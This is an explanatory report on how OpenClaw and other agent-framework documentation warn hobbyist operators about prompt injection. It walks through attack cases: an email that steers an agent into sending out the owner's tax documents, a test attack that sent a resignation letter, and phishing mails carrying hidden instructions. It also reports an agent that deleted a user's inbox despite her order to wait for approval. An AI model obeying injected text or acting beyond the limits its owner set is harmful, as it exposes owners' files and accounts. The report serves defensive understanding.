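# How agent framework documentation tells hobbyist operators about remaining security risk

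## Agents, prompt injection and the risk that remains

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses actions, such as running a command, opening a file or sending a message, and ordinary software carries them out. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, use the programmer Simon Willison's definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." An agent framework is the software that connects the model to tools, accounts and incoming messages. Some frameworks are finished agents, ready to install and talk to, while others are libraries that programmers use to build their own.

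OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its owner's computer, did much to popularize ready-made agents. Its first code appeared in November 2025, and by May 2026 it had more than 360,000 stars (bookmarks) on the code-hosting site GitHub. In *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that it can access local files, browser sessions in which the owner is already logged in, and chat services such as WhatsApp and Signal. Such an agent also reads text written by strangers, which exposes it to prompt injection. An attacker places instructions in a web page, email or document, and the model follows them as though they came from the owner.

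No known method rules out prompt injection, so developers publish their agents with a warning about the risk. Many of the people who need that warning have no training in security.

### An inbox with one hostile message

Suppose someone runs an agent at home and has given it access to an email account and the shell, the command line through which a program can do nearly anything the computer's owner can. The owner asks the agent to summarize the unread mail.

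The agent's runtime, the conventional program around the model, first assembles the system prompt, which contains the agent's name and manner, descriptions of the tools, and usually some security rules. The runtime adds the owner's request below this and passes the text to the model, which responds with a structured request to run the mail-reading tool. The runtime runs the tool, adds the text of twelve emails to the end, and passes everything back to the model for the next step. Pirch and colleagues examined four agents that work this way, including OpenClaw, and found that all four put trusted and untrusted text into one shared context.

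Suppose an owner asks an agent to summarize twelve emails, and one contains a paragraph telling the model to first find the owner's tax documents and forward them to an address given in the email. If the model treats this as part of its task, it will request a file search and then request to send an email. The runtime carries out both requests because the owner gave the agent these tools. The model then writes the summary, which may be all the owner sees, depending on the settings.

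The forwarded tax documents are a hypothetical from OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). The same post describes an attack that succeeded in a test. OpenAI had trained a model to look for weaknesses in its Atlas browser's agent, and that model wrote an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the resignation letter.

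Attack emails can look like ordinary work messages rather than commands. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reprints one that outside researchers reported in 2025. It is a polite note about restructuring that mentions in passing that the recipient's assistant has full authorization to submit an employee's details. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked the agent to go through the day's emails.

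Criminals now send emails of this kind. In October, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* on a campaign analyzed by the security company Barracuda. Each email contained a lure for the recipient and hidden instructions for the assistant that summarizes the inbox. Attackers commonly hide such instructions in HTML comments, invisible text, encoded strings or zero-width characters, so an owner who opens the email may notice nothing. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, so a hobbyist's chance of receiving one of these emails is unknown.

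### A rule in the prompt and a tool that is not there

A system prompt rule against obeying instructions found in emails, or against sending anything without asking, can make an attack harder. But the rule is text in the same list as the hostile email, and later text can override it. David C explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Programmers stop SQL injection with parameterized queries, which prevent the database engine from interpreting a visitor's input as a command. A language model has no such mechanism because it processes instructions and data the same way, predicting the next token, or piece of a word, from all the text so far.

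An agent can also lose a rule without an attacker. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, told her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to wait for her approval. Goldman (2026) reported that it deleted her entire inbox. Yue had tried the same workflow for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software had to condense the conversation, and by her account, quoted on Willison's weblog, the agent lost her instruction at that point. She typed several orders to stop, but they had no effect, and she ran to the computer.

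Now suppose the owner has removed the mail-sending tool. The hostile paragraph may still steer the model into requesting that the documents be emailed, but the request fails because the runtime has no such tool to run. This limit works regardless of how the model interprets the email.

However, it holds only for that tool. If the shell is still available, the model can upload the documents with a shell command. The owner also has to remove the shell or confine it to a sandbox, an environment that can access only the files and network addresses the owner has listed. Even minor mistakes in sandboxing can matter, as they allowed Pirch and colleagues to alter the configuration of IronClaw, an agent whose developers had made security a main aim.

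A prompt-based defense is a protection that works only if the model follows it. Examples include rules in the system prompt, however strongly worded, and labels that mark an email as untrusted. An enforced control is a limit applied by software outside the model, such as a sandbox, a blocked tool or a list of permitted senders. Approval requests, which the agent's software shows the operator before carrying out an action, fit these categories less neatly. The software enforces the pause, but the protection then depends on the operator's answer.

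An agent that has no shell access and cannot send mail can still do harm, because a hostile message can corrupt its summary. The emails in Barracuda's analysis could lead an assistant to present a phishing message as legitimate or urgent, and the owner might then open it. The risk that remains with protections in place is called residual risk, much as in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency. David C applies the term to prompt injection generally and adds that a language model may be unsuitable for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. OpenAI likewise considers the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Newer models have not changed this. For *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, Boero (2026) interviewed five security experts in October 2026 about an attack that even the best models still cannot fend off.

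### How much caution is enough

Adequate caution means using settings and habits that keep the likely damage from a successful prompt injection within what the operator would accept. Small chances add up, so the definition assumes that an attack succeeds. If each hostile email independently had a one percent chance of working, the chance that at least one of 69 would work would be about 50 percent.

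David C likewise says to plan for the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. The post also cites a rule of thumb, from an exchange between Simon Willison and the developer Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of a given party while it processes that party's text. For example, an agent reading a stranger's email should not be able to run commands on the recipient's computer, because the stranger has no right to do so.

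Worrying about the risk is not enough to meet this standard. An operator may have read every warning and still give one agent access to the shell, the mail account and the tax documents. Another operator who has never heard of prompt injection may be adequately cautious by luck, because the agent runs on a spare machine with an empty mailbox. The standard is also weak because it is based on the damage the operator would accept, while a hijacked agent can send fraudulent messages to friends and colleagues who never agreed to the risk.

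### Hobbyist operators and the places where they meet warnings

A hobbyist operator installs and runs an agent for personal use, without a security team. Hobbyists can have any level of skill; Yue, who called her own case a "rookie mistake", is a specialist. Unlike other operators, hobbyists have nobody else to review their setup, so the default settings matter a great deal.

Pirch and colleagues kept to recommended defaults wherever they could because they expected a typical user to do the same. Of the sixteen attacks they tried, all succeeded against OpenClaw and seven against IronClaw. Each attack came through a malicious add-on or a chat contact and counted as successful if it worked once in three attempts, so the results don't show how often a hostile email would succeed. They do show how vulnerable the defaults left each system to the attacks tested. Stricter settings were available,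 but choosing them took expert knowledge that the researchers thought nobody could reasonably expect of an average user.

Security information for hobbyists is scattered across several places. The README, the introductory page of the project's code, is often the first they see. An installation screen may come next, and it may appear only once. The security page is a chapter of the manual that hobbyists have to look for. The vulnerability policy is written for researchers who report flaws, so hobbyists have little reason to open it, although it may also list dangers that the developers don't regard as flaws. The names of settings can also inform or mislead, since an operator who switches on "safe mode" will draw conclusions from the name. Approval requests appear in the middle of a task.

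*A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (Cranor, 2008) places security communications on a scale from passive to active. A security page is passive because the operator can easily ignore it, while an approval request is at the active end because the task can't continue until the operator answers. However, frequent interruptions over small hazards lead to habituation, in which people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it.

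### Six stages from warning to action

A warning works only if the operator comes across it, reads it, understands it, believes that it applies, knows what to do and does it. This sequence condenses two older models, one of which is the communication-human information processing model (C-HIP), developed for product warnings by the psychologist Michael Wogalter and colleagues. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) traces a warning from its source through a channel to a receiver, and then through the receiver's attention, comprehension, beliefs and motivation to behavior. *Preface to the Special Issue*, by Mayhorn and Wogalter, summarizes a later version that splits attention into noticing a warning and keeping attention on it. In both versions, a failure at one stage can stop the warning from reaching the next.

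Cranor adapted C-HIP to computer security, adding questions such as whether users have learned what to do, whether they are capable of doing it, and whether an attacker might interfere with the message. Cranor offers the result as a checklist and notes that people may skip or repeat steps. The six stages should be applied just as flexibly.

The warning "Content the agent reads may contain malicious instructions" is true, but it can fail at any stage for the owner of the inbox.

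| Stage | Counterpart in the models | How the sentence can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Meets it | Attention switch | It is on a security page that the owner never opens |
| Reads it | Attention maintenance | The owner scrolls past it to the installation command |
| Understands it | Comprehension | The owner takes "content" to mean attachments, not the text of an email |
| Believes it applies | Attitudes and beliefs | Only the owner can give the agent orders, so strangers seem shut out |
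| Knows what to do | Knowledge acquisition | The sentence names no setting to change |
| Does it | Motivation, capability, behavior | Without outgoing mail, the agent is no longer worth having |

A hostile email can reach an agent like OpenClaw even when the owner has correctly set up the gateway that checks who may talk to it. The gateway keeps strangers out of the conversation, but the agent fetches the email with its own mail-reading tool, at the owner's request. It is therefore easy for owners to believe, mistakenly, that the gateway protects them from such emails.

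Placement and wording affect the earlier stages. Wogalter and colleagues cite an experiment in which 98 percent of participants noticed a warning attached to the file cabinet they had to use, and they conclude that warnings work best close to the hazard in time and space. Their recommended warning includes a signal word, the hazard, its consequences and instructions for avoiding it. The example sentence includes only the hazard, softened by "may", a hedge that limits the claim without indicating how much. A fuller version would state that an email can make the agent send out private files, and would name the tool to switch off. Most of this research concerns physical products and their labels, so applying it to software agents is an inference, though a plausible one.

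Experience can also weaken belief. In the studies that Wogalter and colleagues review, people familiar with a product perceived less hazard in it and were less likely to comply with its warnings, while those who had been injured, or knew someone who had, intended to take more care. An owner gains this kind of familiarity when an agent handles a test inbox for weeks without trouble, as Yue's had.

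At the last stage, Cranor uses two terms from the design researcher Don Norman. People face a gulf of execution when they know what they want to do but cannot find the control for it. They face a gulf of evaluation when they have changed something but cannot tell whether the change took effect. An owner trying to turn on a sandbox by editing a configuration file can run into both.

If four in five operators got through each stage, only about a quarter would get through all six. This figure is hypothetical, but it helps to explain why Cranor treats warnings as a last resort and prefers a well-chosen default wherever the software can make the decision. For example, an agent whose shell is sandboxed by default protects even operators who haven't read the documentation.

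## OpenClaw's security page before and after its 2026 rewrite

The developer Peter Steinberger created OpenClaw. Its central program, the gateway, passes incoming chat messages to a language model the owner chooses. ShiftMag's *I Tried to Get OpenClaw to Betray Me* reports that getting from the installation command to an agent reading Gmail took fifteen minutes. Attackers can exploit that access, and HiddenLayer's *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* gives a worked example of an attack hidden in a web page.

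Owners who want to understand this danger have to look for OpenClaw's security documentation, which the developers rewrote during 2026. In May it was one very long page. By September they had split it into separate pages and changed their account of prompt injection. By October the landing page had a new, more reassuring opening.

### From an unsolved problem to a matter of model choice

In May, OpenClaw's developers called their software "both a product and an experiment" and wrote that there was no "perfectly secure" setup. They also wrote that "even with strong system prompts, prompt injection is not solved." They described rules in the system prompt as "soft guidance only" and said hard enforcement had to come from tool restrictions, approval requests for commands, sandboxing and lists of permitted senders, all of which the operator could switch off. They put the choice of model last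 in a list of things that help.

By July, the key sentence in OpenClaw's *Security* was narrower, stating that prompt injection is "not solved by system prompt guardrails alone". A reader could conclude from this that guardrails combined with something else solve the problem, which the May sentence had presented as open.

In September OpenClaw's developers moved the passage to its own page, *Prompt injection*. After a one-sentence definition, they write, "Model choice now carries real weight here." They then cite a contest with 272,000 attacks in 41 scenarios. Attacks succeeded 0.5 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0 percent against Sonnet 4.5, 1.3 percent against Haiku 4.5 and 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The developers conclude that choosing one of their recommended models is real protection, "not just a soft guardrail".

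The developers caution that human attackers who adapt to a defense still succeed more than 80 percent of the time, and that smaller or older models remain easier to steer. They therefore advise owners to treat model choice as "your first and cheapest layer" and to keep enforced controls for anything "whose blast radius you would not accept on a bad day". That last clause may be the most useful in the rewrite because it bases the decision on the damage owners could accept, which is also the test for adequate caution.

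By this point on the page, an owner has seen one very small number and one very large number, both without a cited source.

### What 0.5 percent is a percentage of

The small number comes from a competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The security company Gray Swan ran it with several AI developers and government institutes, and 464 people took part. Each scenario gave an agent an ordinary job and let the attacker insert text in one place. For example, a user asks an agent to check for urgent mail, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing email. The attacker has to make the agent mark a message about an important deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

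Participants could try as many versions of an attack as they liked, look at the agent's response each time, and ask for a verdict only when an attack seemed to have worked. The attack success rate is the number of attacks judged successful divided by all attempts, including abandoned drafts. Across 13 models, 8,648 of 271,588 attempts succeeded, or 3.2 percent. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, so its 0.5 percent rate means roughly 60 attacks succeeded.

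An attack usually had to pass two tests. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a judging prompt scored whether the agent's final reply avoided revealing the attack. OpenClaw's developers mention this rule but not its exceptions. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both tests, seven used only the check on the action, and two used only the judgment of the reply.

The rule greatly lowers the published figures. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, and about 53 percent of those cases also met the rule's condition on the reply, which gives the published 8.5 percent. For Opus 4.5, only 23.7 percent of the cases met that condition. If the same arithmetic holds, it carried out the harmful action in about 2 percent of attempts, about four times the rate that OpenClaw's readers see. If an agent sends its owner's tax documents to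 a stranger, the owner is harmed even if the agent's summary admits it.

The same competition supports several other figures for the same two models:

| What the figure counts | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded under the competition's rules | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Attempts in which the agent did the harmful thing, hidden or not | about 2% (derived) | about 16% |
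| Scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded | 35% (13 of 37) | 100% (37 of 37) |
| Proven attacks that succeeded when the organizers reran them | 2.5% | 45% |

The organizers left four pilot scenarios out of the reported rates, so the third row has 37 scenarios instead of 41. For the last row, they took 2,679 attacks that had succeeded against at least one model and ran each one against every model that could process it.

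The 0.5 percent is the share of participants' attempts that worked, with good and bad attempts averaged together. It doesn't measure a hobbyist operator's risk from a serious attacker, who can rehearse. Anyone can install OpenClaw, connect the same model, test drafts in private and send only the one that worked. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models where they had first worked, those on the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. The 44 attacks in the collection that had beaten Opus 4.5 also worked on every other model, at rates between 44 and 81 percent.

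The contest was also harsher than ordinary use in other ways. Participants saw the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, while a stranger emailing a hobbyist would have to guess both. Most of the models ran without extended reasoning, and the organizers asked vendors to switch off their attack filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks and warn against using them to measure security in real use. They add that even a low rate matters for agents that process thousands of outside texts a day. OpenClaw's page mentions none of this, and the figures there look like properties of the models.

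The page is also only partly right about which models to choose. Its claim that robustness "tracked capability within a model family" is right for the three Claude models, but across families the relationship was weak and could have been due to chance (correlation −0.31, p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a test of scientific knowledge, yet attacks succeeded against Gemini nearly twice as often. The family and its training mattered more than capability. An owner who followed OpenClaw's advice to use the "latest-generation, best-tier model" without considering who made it could have chosen Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least robust model in the contest.

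### Success above 80 percent

The 80 percent figure is harder to trace. Its most likely source is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which reports attack success rates above 90 percent against most of the twelve published defenses it tested. OpenClaw's wording is closer to *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026), a review of 78 studies that reports success rates above 85 percent against "state-of-the-art defenses" once attackers adapt. Neither paper gives 80 percent as its main figure, so OpenClaw's developers may have rounded down or used another source.

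An adaptive attacker studies the defense and keeps changing the attack until it works. Nasr and colleagues automated this with a program that repeatedly proposes versions of an attack, scores the results, and uses the scores to write better versions. They also held a contest with more than 500 human participants. Their success rate is essentially the share of test cases in which the attacker eventually got through, so failed attempts before a success don't lower it, as they did in Gray Swan's competition.

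How well a defense appears to work can depend heavily on how it is tested. In results from Nasr and colleagues, Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, let through 2 percent of attacks from a fixed list and 96 percent after an adaptive search. For Spotlighting, which adds markers to show the model which text to trust, the rate rose from about 1 percent to above 95 percent. OpenClaw uses a related technique: it wraps outside text in markers that label it as external and untrusted. Nasr and colleagues did not test OpenClaw's markers, but their results give little reason to expect the markers to stop a patient attacker.

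In the caveat, OpenClaw's developers also attribute the high rates to human attackers who break models, but most of the percentages in *The Attacker Moves Second* came from automated attacks. The targets were defenses added to models, some of which were weaker than those in OpenClaw's list. On a subset of scenarios where the automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, the human participants as a group succeeded every time.

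The 0.5 percent figure is a share of attempts and "above 80%" is a share of targets, so the two don't contradict each other. The closest figure for Opus 4.5 to a share of targets is 13 of 37 scenarios. Readers can't tell from the September page that the two percentages measure different things, and could easily think the small number describes good models and the large one describes bad models.

### How newer models score

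OpenClaw's figures were already old when they appeared on the page. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan first held its competition in the last quarter of 2025 and repeated it several times up to August 2026.

Newer models resist attacks better in some comparisons. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their collection of proven attacks, 16 percent worked against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In June, Willison (2026) discussed a public challenge to break into a personal assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, in which about 6,000 attempts had failed. Willison took this as a sign that the labs' training works, but still advised against deploying a system where an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

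*BrowseSafe++* (2026), published in October, is especially helpful because it includes both kinds of figure for the same models. Its researchers gave seven agents 1,024 tasks, each with an injected instruction. If the original injection failed, they revised it and tried again, up to 64 attempts in all. Three of the seven models were:

| Model | Original injection | Within 64 attempts | Within 64 attempts, attacks meant to change something |
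|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% |

GPT-5.5 starts at 0.49 percent, almost exactly the rate that OpenClaw reports for Opus 4.5, and ends at 65 percent. The attacker learned from its failures, because 64 independent attempts at the starting rate would succeed on only about 27 percent of tasks. Sonnet 5 looks like the weakest of the three models in the first column but is by far the strongest under repeated attempts.

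The last column covers attacks that try to alter something in an application. Haiku 4.5 failed on more than seven times as many of these tasks as Sonnet 5, so OpenClaw's developers are right that model choice matters. But Sonnet 5 still failed on about one in thirteen, and on 41 percent of tasks where the attacker only wanted to corrupt the agent's answer. The second figure also matters to owners who rely on an agent's summaries of incoming mail. In November, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reported that the strongest automated attackers still succeed against even the most robust models it covered.

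### The model comes last, and first

The September rewrite left an older principle in place on a neighboring page, OpenClaw's *Security trust model*. There, the developers put identity first (who can talk to the agent), then scope (where it can act), and "model last", which means designing the system on the assumption that somebody can manipulate the model. But on the injection page, model choice is the first layer.

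A careful reader can reconcile the two orderings by treating a strong model as an easy first step and designing the rest of the setup on the assumption that the model will fail. The developers come close to this on the injection page, where they tell owners to keep hard enforcement where the possible damage is unacceptable. But they never connect the two orderings, and an owner may well read only one of the pages. In May and July they also ranked six priorities for fixing the problems that OpenClaw's audit command finds, and model choice was last.

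The word "cheapest" is also odd, because the developers warn against "smaller/cheaper models" later on the same page. The layer they call cheapest therefore requires a more expensive model, which the owner pays for with every request. Blocking a tool is free, though the owner loses the use of it. The developers may have meant that changing the model takes the least effort, which is true.

The phrase "not just a soft guardrail" does more harm, because it weakens the distinction that the May page had drawn. Even when a model resists 99.5 percent of attempts, protection still depends on how it responds to each hostile text, whereas a blocked tool is an enforced control. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) provides some evidence that this difference holds up against attackers who adapt. It covers Progent, which enforces a policy on tool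 use from outside the model. Without Progent, attacks succeeded in 58 percent of cases in a simulated Slack workspace and 19 percent in a banking application. With it, the average success rate was 4.2 percent, and an attack adapted to the defense succeeded in 2.6 percent of cases. The adapted attack used a single hand-made template, and the paper calls the contrast with other defenses "suggestive, not conclusive".

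### What the default settings leave open

Both versions of the documentation recommend enforced controls, and OpenClaw turns some of them on by default. The gateway accepts connections only from the owner's computer and requires a token. A stranger who sends a direct message gets a pairing code, and the agent ignores the message until the owner approves the sender. The agent's browser can't open private network addresses.

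The defaults for commands are much looser. Sandboxing is opt-in, and without it the shell runs directly on the gateway's computer. The two command settings default to `security="full"` and `ask="off"`, which let the agent run any command without an approval request. These defaults were the same in May and September.

In May and July the page also included a configuration to copy, under the heading "Hardened baseline in 60 seconds". It blocks the shell, file tools and automation tools, and leaves the agent with little more than messaging. The developers advised owners to start there and to restore tools selectively for agents they trust. Further down, the May page had a similarly named configuration, the "Secure baseline", which protects against far less, although the developers also described it as a "safe default".

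| | Default | "Secure baseline" | "Hardened baseline" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections to the gateway | This computer only | This computer only | This computer only |
| Messages from strangers | Pairing code | Pairing code | Pairing code |
| Shell commands | Run without asking | Run without asking | Blocked |
| File tools | Not confined to the agent's own folder | Not confined to the agent's own folder | Blocked |
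| Sandbox | Off | Off | Off |

The "Secure baseline" matches the default configuration on the points in this table. A sentence below it tells owners who also want safer tool execution to add a sandbox and block dangerous tools, but only for agents that serve someone other than the owner. Someone who copied the baseline and stopped reading would have an unrestricted shell, despite the baseline's name.

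With default settings, the pairing code doesn't stop the earlier email about the owner's tax documents, because the agent fetches the email itself. The only remaining defenses are the model's own resistance to the attack and the markers around the email, which work only if the model follows them. If these fail, the model requests one shell command to search for the documents and another to upload them, and OpenClaw runs both without asking the owner. Under the hardened baseline, the search fails because the agent has neither a shell nor file tools. This reduces the risk, but the attacker could still corrupt the summary or try to make the agent send messages.

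Many people install OpenClaw so that it can run programs and work with their files, and the hardened baseline removes those abilities. A sandbox is a compromise, but OpenClaw's standard one needs Docker, a separate program for running software in isolated containers, which hobbyists must also install and understand.

The developers give trust as their reason for the defaults. They built OpenClaw for one operator (the September version adds teams whose members trust each other), and they call running commands without approval "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself". In May and July they also told owners to tighten the setting "only when your threat model needs approval or allowlist guardrails". Accordingly, they close reports that show a successful prompt injection but no broken control.

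The argument for this setting is sensible as long as every instruction comes from the owner. An owner who types a request has already decided to trust the agent with it, and an agent that stopped before every command would be slow and annoying to use. But when the agent reads email, the text can contain instructions from someone else, even if the operator is trusted. The developers know this, because they write in every version of the page that injection can happen "even if only you can message the bot". The advice on when to tighten the setting also assumes that hobbyists have a threat model, meaning a considered view of who might attack them and how, when many will have opened the page to find that out.

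### Better information behind a more reassuring door

Parts of the September rewrite improve on the May page. The numbers have problems, but they give owners a reason to avoid weak models, which the May page's hedge, "significantly less robust", did not. The advice on email is also new and concrete. OpenClaw can start the agent automatically when mail arrives in Gmail, with a separate conversation for each message. The developers now explain that the agent keeps all its tools and permissions in these conversations. They recommend sending untrusted mail to a "reader agent", which has no dangerous tools and passes a summary to the main agent. They also point out that agents can message one another by default, so owners need to restrict that channel as well. An owner who followed all of this advice would be much safer than one on the default settings.

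But it takes work to get there, and the changes in tone all make the risk sound smaller. The May text began with the unsolved problem and ended with the choice of model, while the September text begins with the model and a row of small percentages. The passage no longer includes the phrase "soft guidance only". The instruction not to run weak models on untrusted content was in a box marked "Warning" in July, but by September the box was marked "Note", with the instruction unchanged. In research on product warnings, a signal word is one of the recommended parts of a warning, and "note" doesn't signal danger.

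The landing page changed the most. In September, it still opened with the limits of the design, namely that one gateway should serve only people who trust each other. The version stored in October, OpenClaw's *Security*, opens with "OpenClaw ships with conservative defaults." It cites the local-only gateway, the pairing codes and the restrictions on group chats, lists a few exceptions, then adds, "Run on those defaults and you are in good shape". It calls the other pages "the deep end", for owners who want to harden their setup as they expose more of it.

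The defaults behind that assurance all concern who can reach the agent. They can fairly be called "conservative" on that point, and the danger is real, since the developers attribute most failures to somebody messaging the agent and getting what they asked for. The only default the opening mentions about what the agent can do is that an agent with access to the messaging tool can send messages across conversations and chat services. It leaves out that commands run without approval and that the sandbox is off, and neither of those defaults is conservative. An owner with a correctly paired WhatsApp account and an agent that reads email fits the description of being "in good shape" but is still fully open to the attack on the tax documents.

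The rewrite therefore better informs owners who click through to the injection page, and they benefit if they act on all of it. It gives more reassurance to owners who stop at the landing page, but they no longer see the May version's early warning that no setup is perfectly secure, or its advice to start with the smallest access that works. Hobbyists in a hurry are more likely to stop there. They now read a stronger case for relying on the model, but the settings that determine what a hijacked model can do have not changed.

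## The warning OpenClaw shows at installation

An owner can set up OpenClaw without opening the security page. Owners usually set it up by running `openclaw onboard`, a program that asks questions in the terminal. The program first shows a security warning, which the owner must accept before choosing a model or connecting a chat service.

### One danger and a long list of instructions

In early 2026, OpenClaw's warning had about 110 words under the title "Security warning — please read." The table marks which lines state a danger, a consequence or an action.

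| Line | Type |
|---|---|
| OpenClaw is a "hobby project", still in beta, with "sharp edges" | Danger, unspecified |
| The bot can read files and run actions "if tools are enabled" | Danger |
| "A bad prompt can trick it into doing unsafe things." | Danger and consequence |
| People not comfortable with basic security and access control shouldn't run it | Action |
| Ask someone experienced before enabling tools or exposing the agent to the internet | Action |
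| Recommended baseline, in four points | Action |
| Run two security audit commands regularly | Action |
| "Must read", with a link to the security page | Action |

The "hobby project" label accurately describes how finished the software is. But "sharp edges" suggests bugs that the developers will eventually fix, and prompt injection would remain a risk even in a finished product.

Only the line about a bad prompt describes prompt injection. It is direct, with no hedge apart from "can", and a beginner can follow it. But most people know a "prompt" as the text they type into a chatbot, so an owner who is the only person typing could easily conclude that bad prompts come from other people's chats or from the owner's own clumsy requests. The warning never mentions that an email or a web page can contain one. The closest it comes is the phrase "untrusted inboxes", in the advice on choosing a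 model. The warning is also vague about the consequences, since "unsafe things" could mean anything from deleting a file to sending tax documents to a stranger.

One line of the warning tells people not to use OpenClaw, which is something few developers say about their own product. However, the line leaves owners to judge their own competence, and someone who has never heard of prompt injection may feel comfortable. The advice to ask someone experienced is sound for owners who know such a person.

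### The baseline and the setup that follows it

The recommended baseline has four points:

- restrict who can message the agent, and in group chats have it respond only when somebody mentions it
- use a sandbox and give the agent as few tools as possible
- keep secrets out of the files it can reach
- use the strongest available model if the agent has tools or reads untrusted mail

These are good recommendations, but the setup program carries out only some of them. The July version of OpenClaw's *Onboarding reference* lists the steps that follow the warning. Strangers who message the agent get a pairing code by default, which covers much of the first recommendation. The step for choosing a model repeats the advice to pick a strong one and mentions prompt injection as a reason. No step offers to turn on sandboxing, which is off by default.

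The default setup goes against the advice on secrets. It saves API keys, the credentials that let the agent use a paid model, as plain text in a folder inside the owner's home directory, where an agent with an unsandboxed shell can read them. Owners can have the program store a reference to the key instead, but they need to know the option exists.

The phrase "if tools are enabled" also wrongly suggests that a new owner starts with tools off. By May, according to OpenClaw's *Onboarding (macOS app)*, local setup gave new agents a "coding" profile that includes tools for handling files and running programs. An owner who meant to ask for help before enabling tools would have finished setup with them already on.

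The warning relies on its "must read" link for everything it doesn't explain. The confirmation question comes directly below the link, and the program doesn't check whether the owner has opened the page.

### Three versions of the question

The early question asked owners to confirm that they understood the software was "powerful and inherently risky". The warning was vague, but it applied to everyone who installed OpenClaw.

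By March, OpenClaw's developers had replaced the question. Owners now confirmed that the software was "personal-by-default" and that shared use "requires lock-down". The warning above the question had grown by about half, and all five new lines were about several people using one agent or inbox. According to one, everyone who can message an agent with tools shares its powers. The developers had also raised the standard for running OpenClaw at all, from comfort with "basic security" to comfort with "security hardening".

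Dated lines in OpenClaw's repository suggest when the emphasis changed. The instructions for the Mac app gained a security notice on February 5, and the text about "one trusted operator" dates from February 26.

Sharing an agent is dangerous, and the new question matched the developers' view that security begins with who can talk to the agent. But it was a poor question for a hobbyist who is the only user of an agent with access to their email. That owner could truthfully answer yes, conclude that the warning was for other people, and continue. Of the six stages from warning to action, the warning would then fail at the one where readers have to believe that it applies to them.

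The July reference describes a third question, which has owners confirm that agents are powerful and that "full system access is risky". This is better for the solitary owner because it covers what the agent can do to the computer. None of the three questions mentions that the agent's instructions could come from text written by a stranger.

### A default of no, a stored yes and a flag

In both the early and the March versions, the preselected answer is "no", and pressing Enter without changing it cancels the setup with the message "risk not accepted". This is a sensible default because it stops anyone who presses Enter at every question. A later question in the early setup program, about installing a command-line convenience, has "yes" preselected.

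The early version of the program asked the question every time it ran. By July, it stored the acknowledgement in OpenClaw's configuration file as `wizard.securityAcknowledgedAt` and stopped asking once that entry existed. This spares owners a repeated question, which they might learn to accept without thinking. But the only warning comes before the agent has a model or a mailbox, so an owner who connects Gmail three weeks later last saw it three weeks before the risk to their email began.

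The developers provide the `--accept-risk` flag for automated setups, where no one is present to answer the question. In the July version, an automated setup stops with an error unless the flag is set. In the March code, the program checks for the flag first and, if it is set, skips both the warning text and the question.

Whether an owner sees the warning therefore depends on who wrote the installation command. Readers who follow a tutorial that uses `openclaw onboard --install-daemon` still see it. One person who ran that command posted the English text online with an AI's explanation in Chinese, under the title *OpenClaw Security warning(AI解释)*. If the tutorial's command includes `--accept-risk`, readers who paste it accept the risk without seeing the warning. Their only clue is the flag's name, in a command that may be ten lines long. When a script or a friend does the whole installation,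 the owner doesn't see the flag either, and someone else has accepted the risk of an agent that will read the owner's mail.

The developers' documentation makes this easy to do by accident. The July reference includes complete commands to copy that already contain the flag. These commands are meant for people automating an installation, who may well know what they are accepting, but a tutorial writer can reuse them for readers who don't.

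In a later version of the Mac app's instructions, OpenClaw's developers list reading the security notice as a step in the manual setup. The app opens that setup if the owner chooses it or if the automatic setup can't finish, so owners whose automatic setup works may also miss the notice.

An organizer can replace the missing warning with a better one. NVIDIA wrote its own safety list for an event where staff helped visitors install OpenClaw. The list tells visitors never to connect real accounts, to create test accounts with minimal permissions, and to revoke all access afterwards. If an owner followed it, the agent could not reach their tax documents. However, visitors acknowledge the terms just by taking part, which is even weaker evidence than a click that they have read them.

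### What a click proves

A stored acknowledgement proves at most that somebody answered yes at a certain time. Research on other installation and consent screens gives reasons to doubt that it is evidence of much more.

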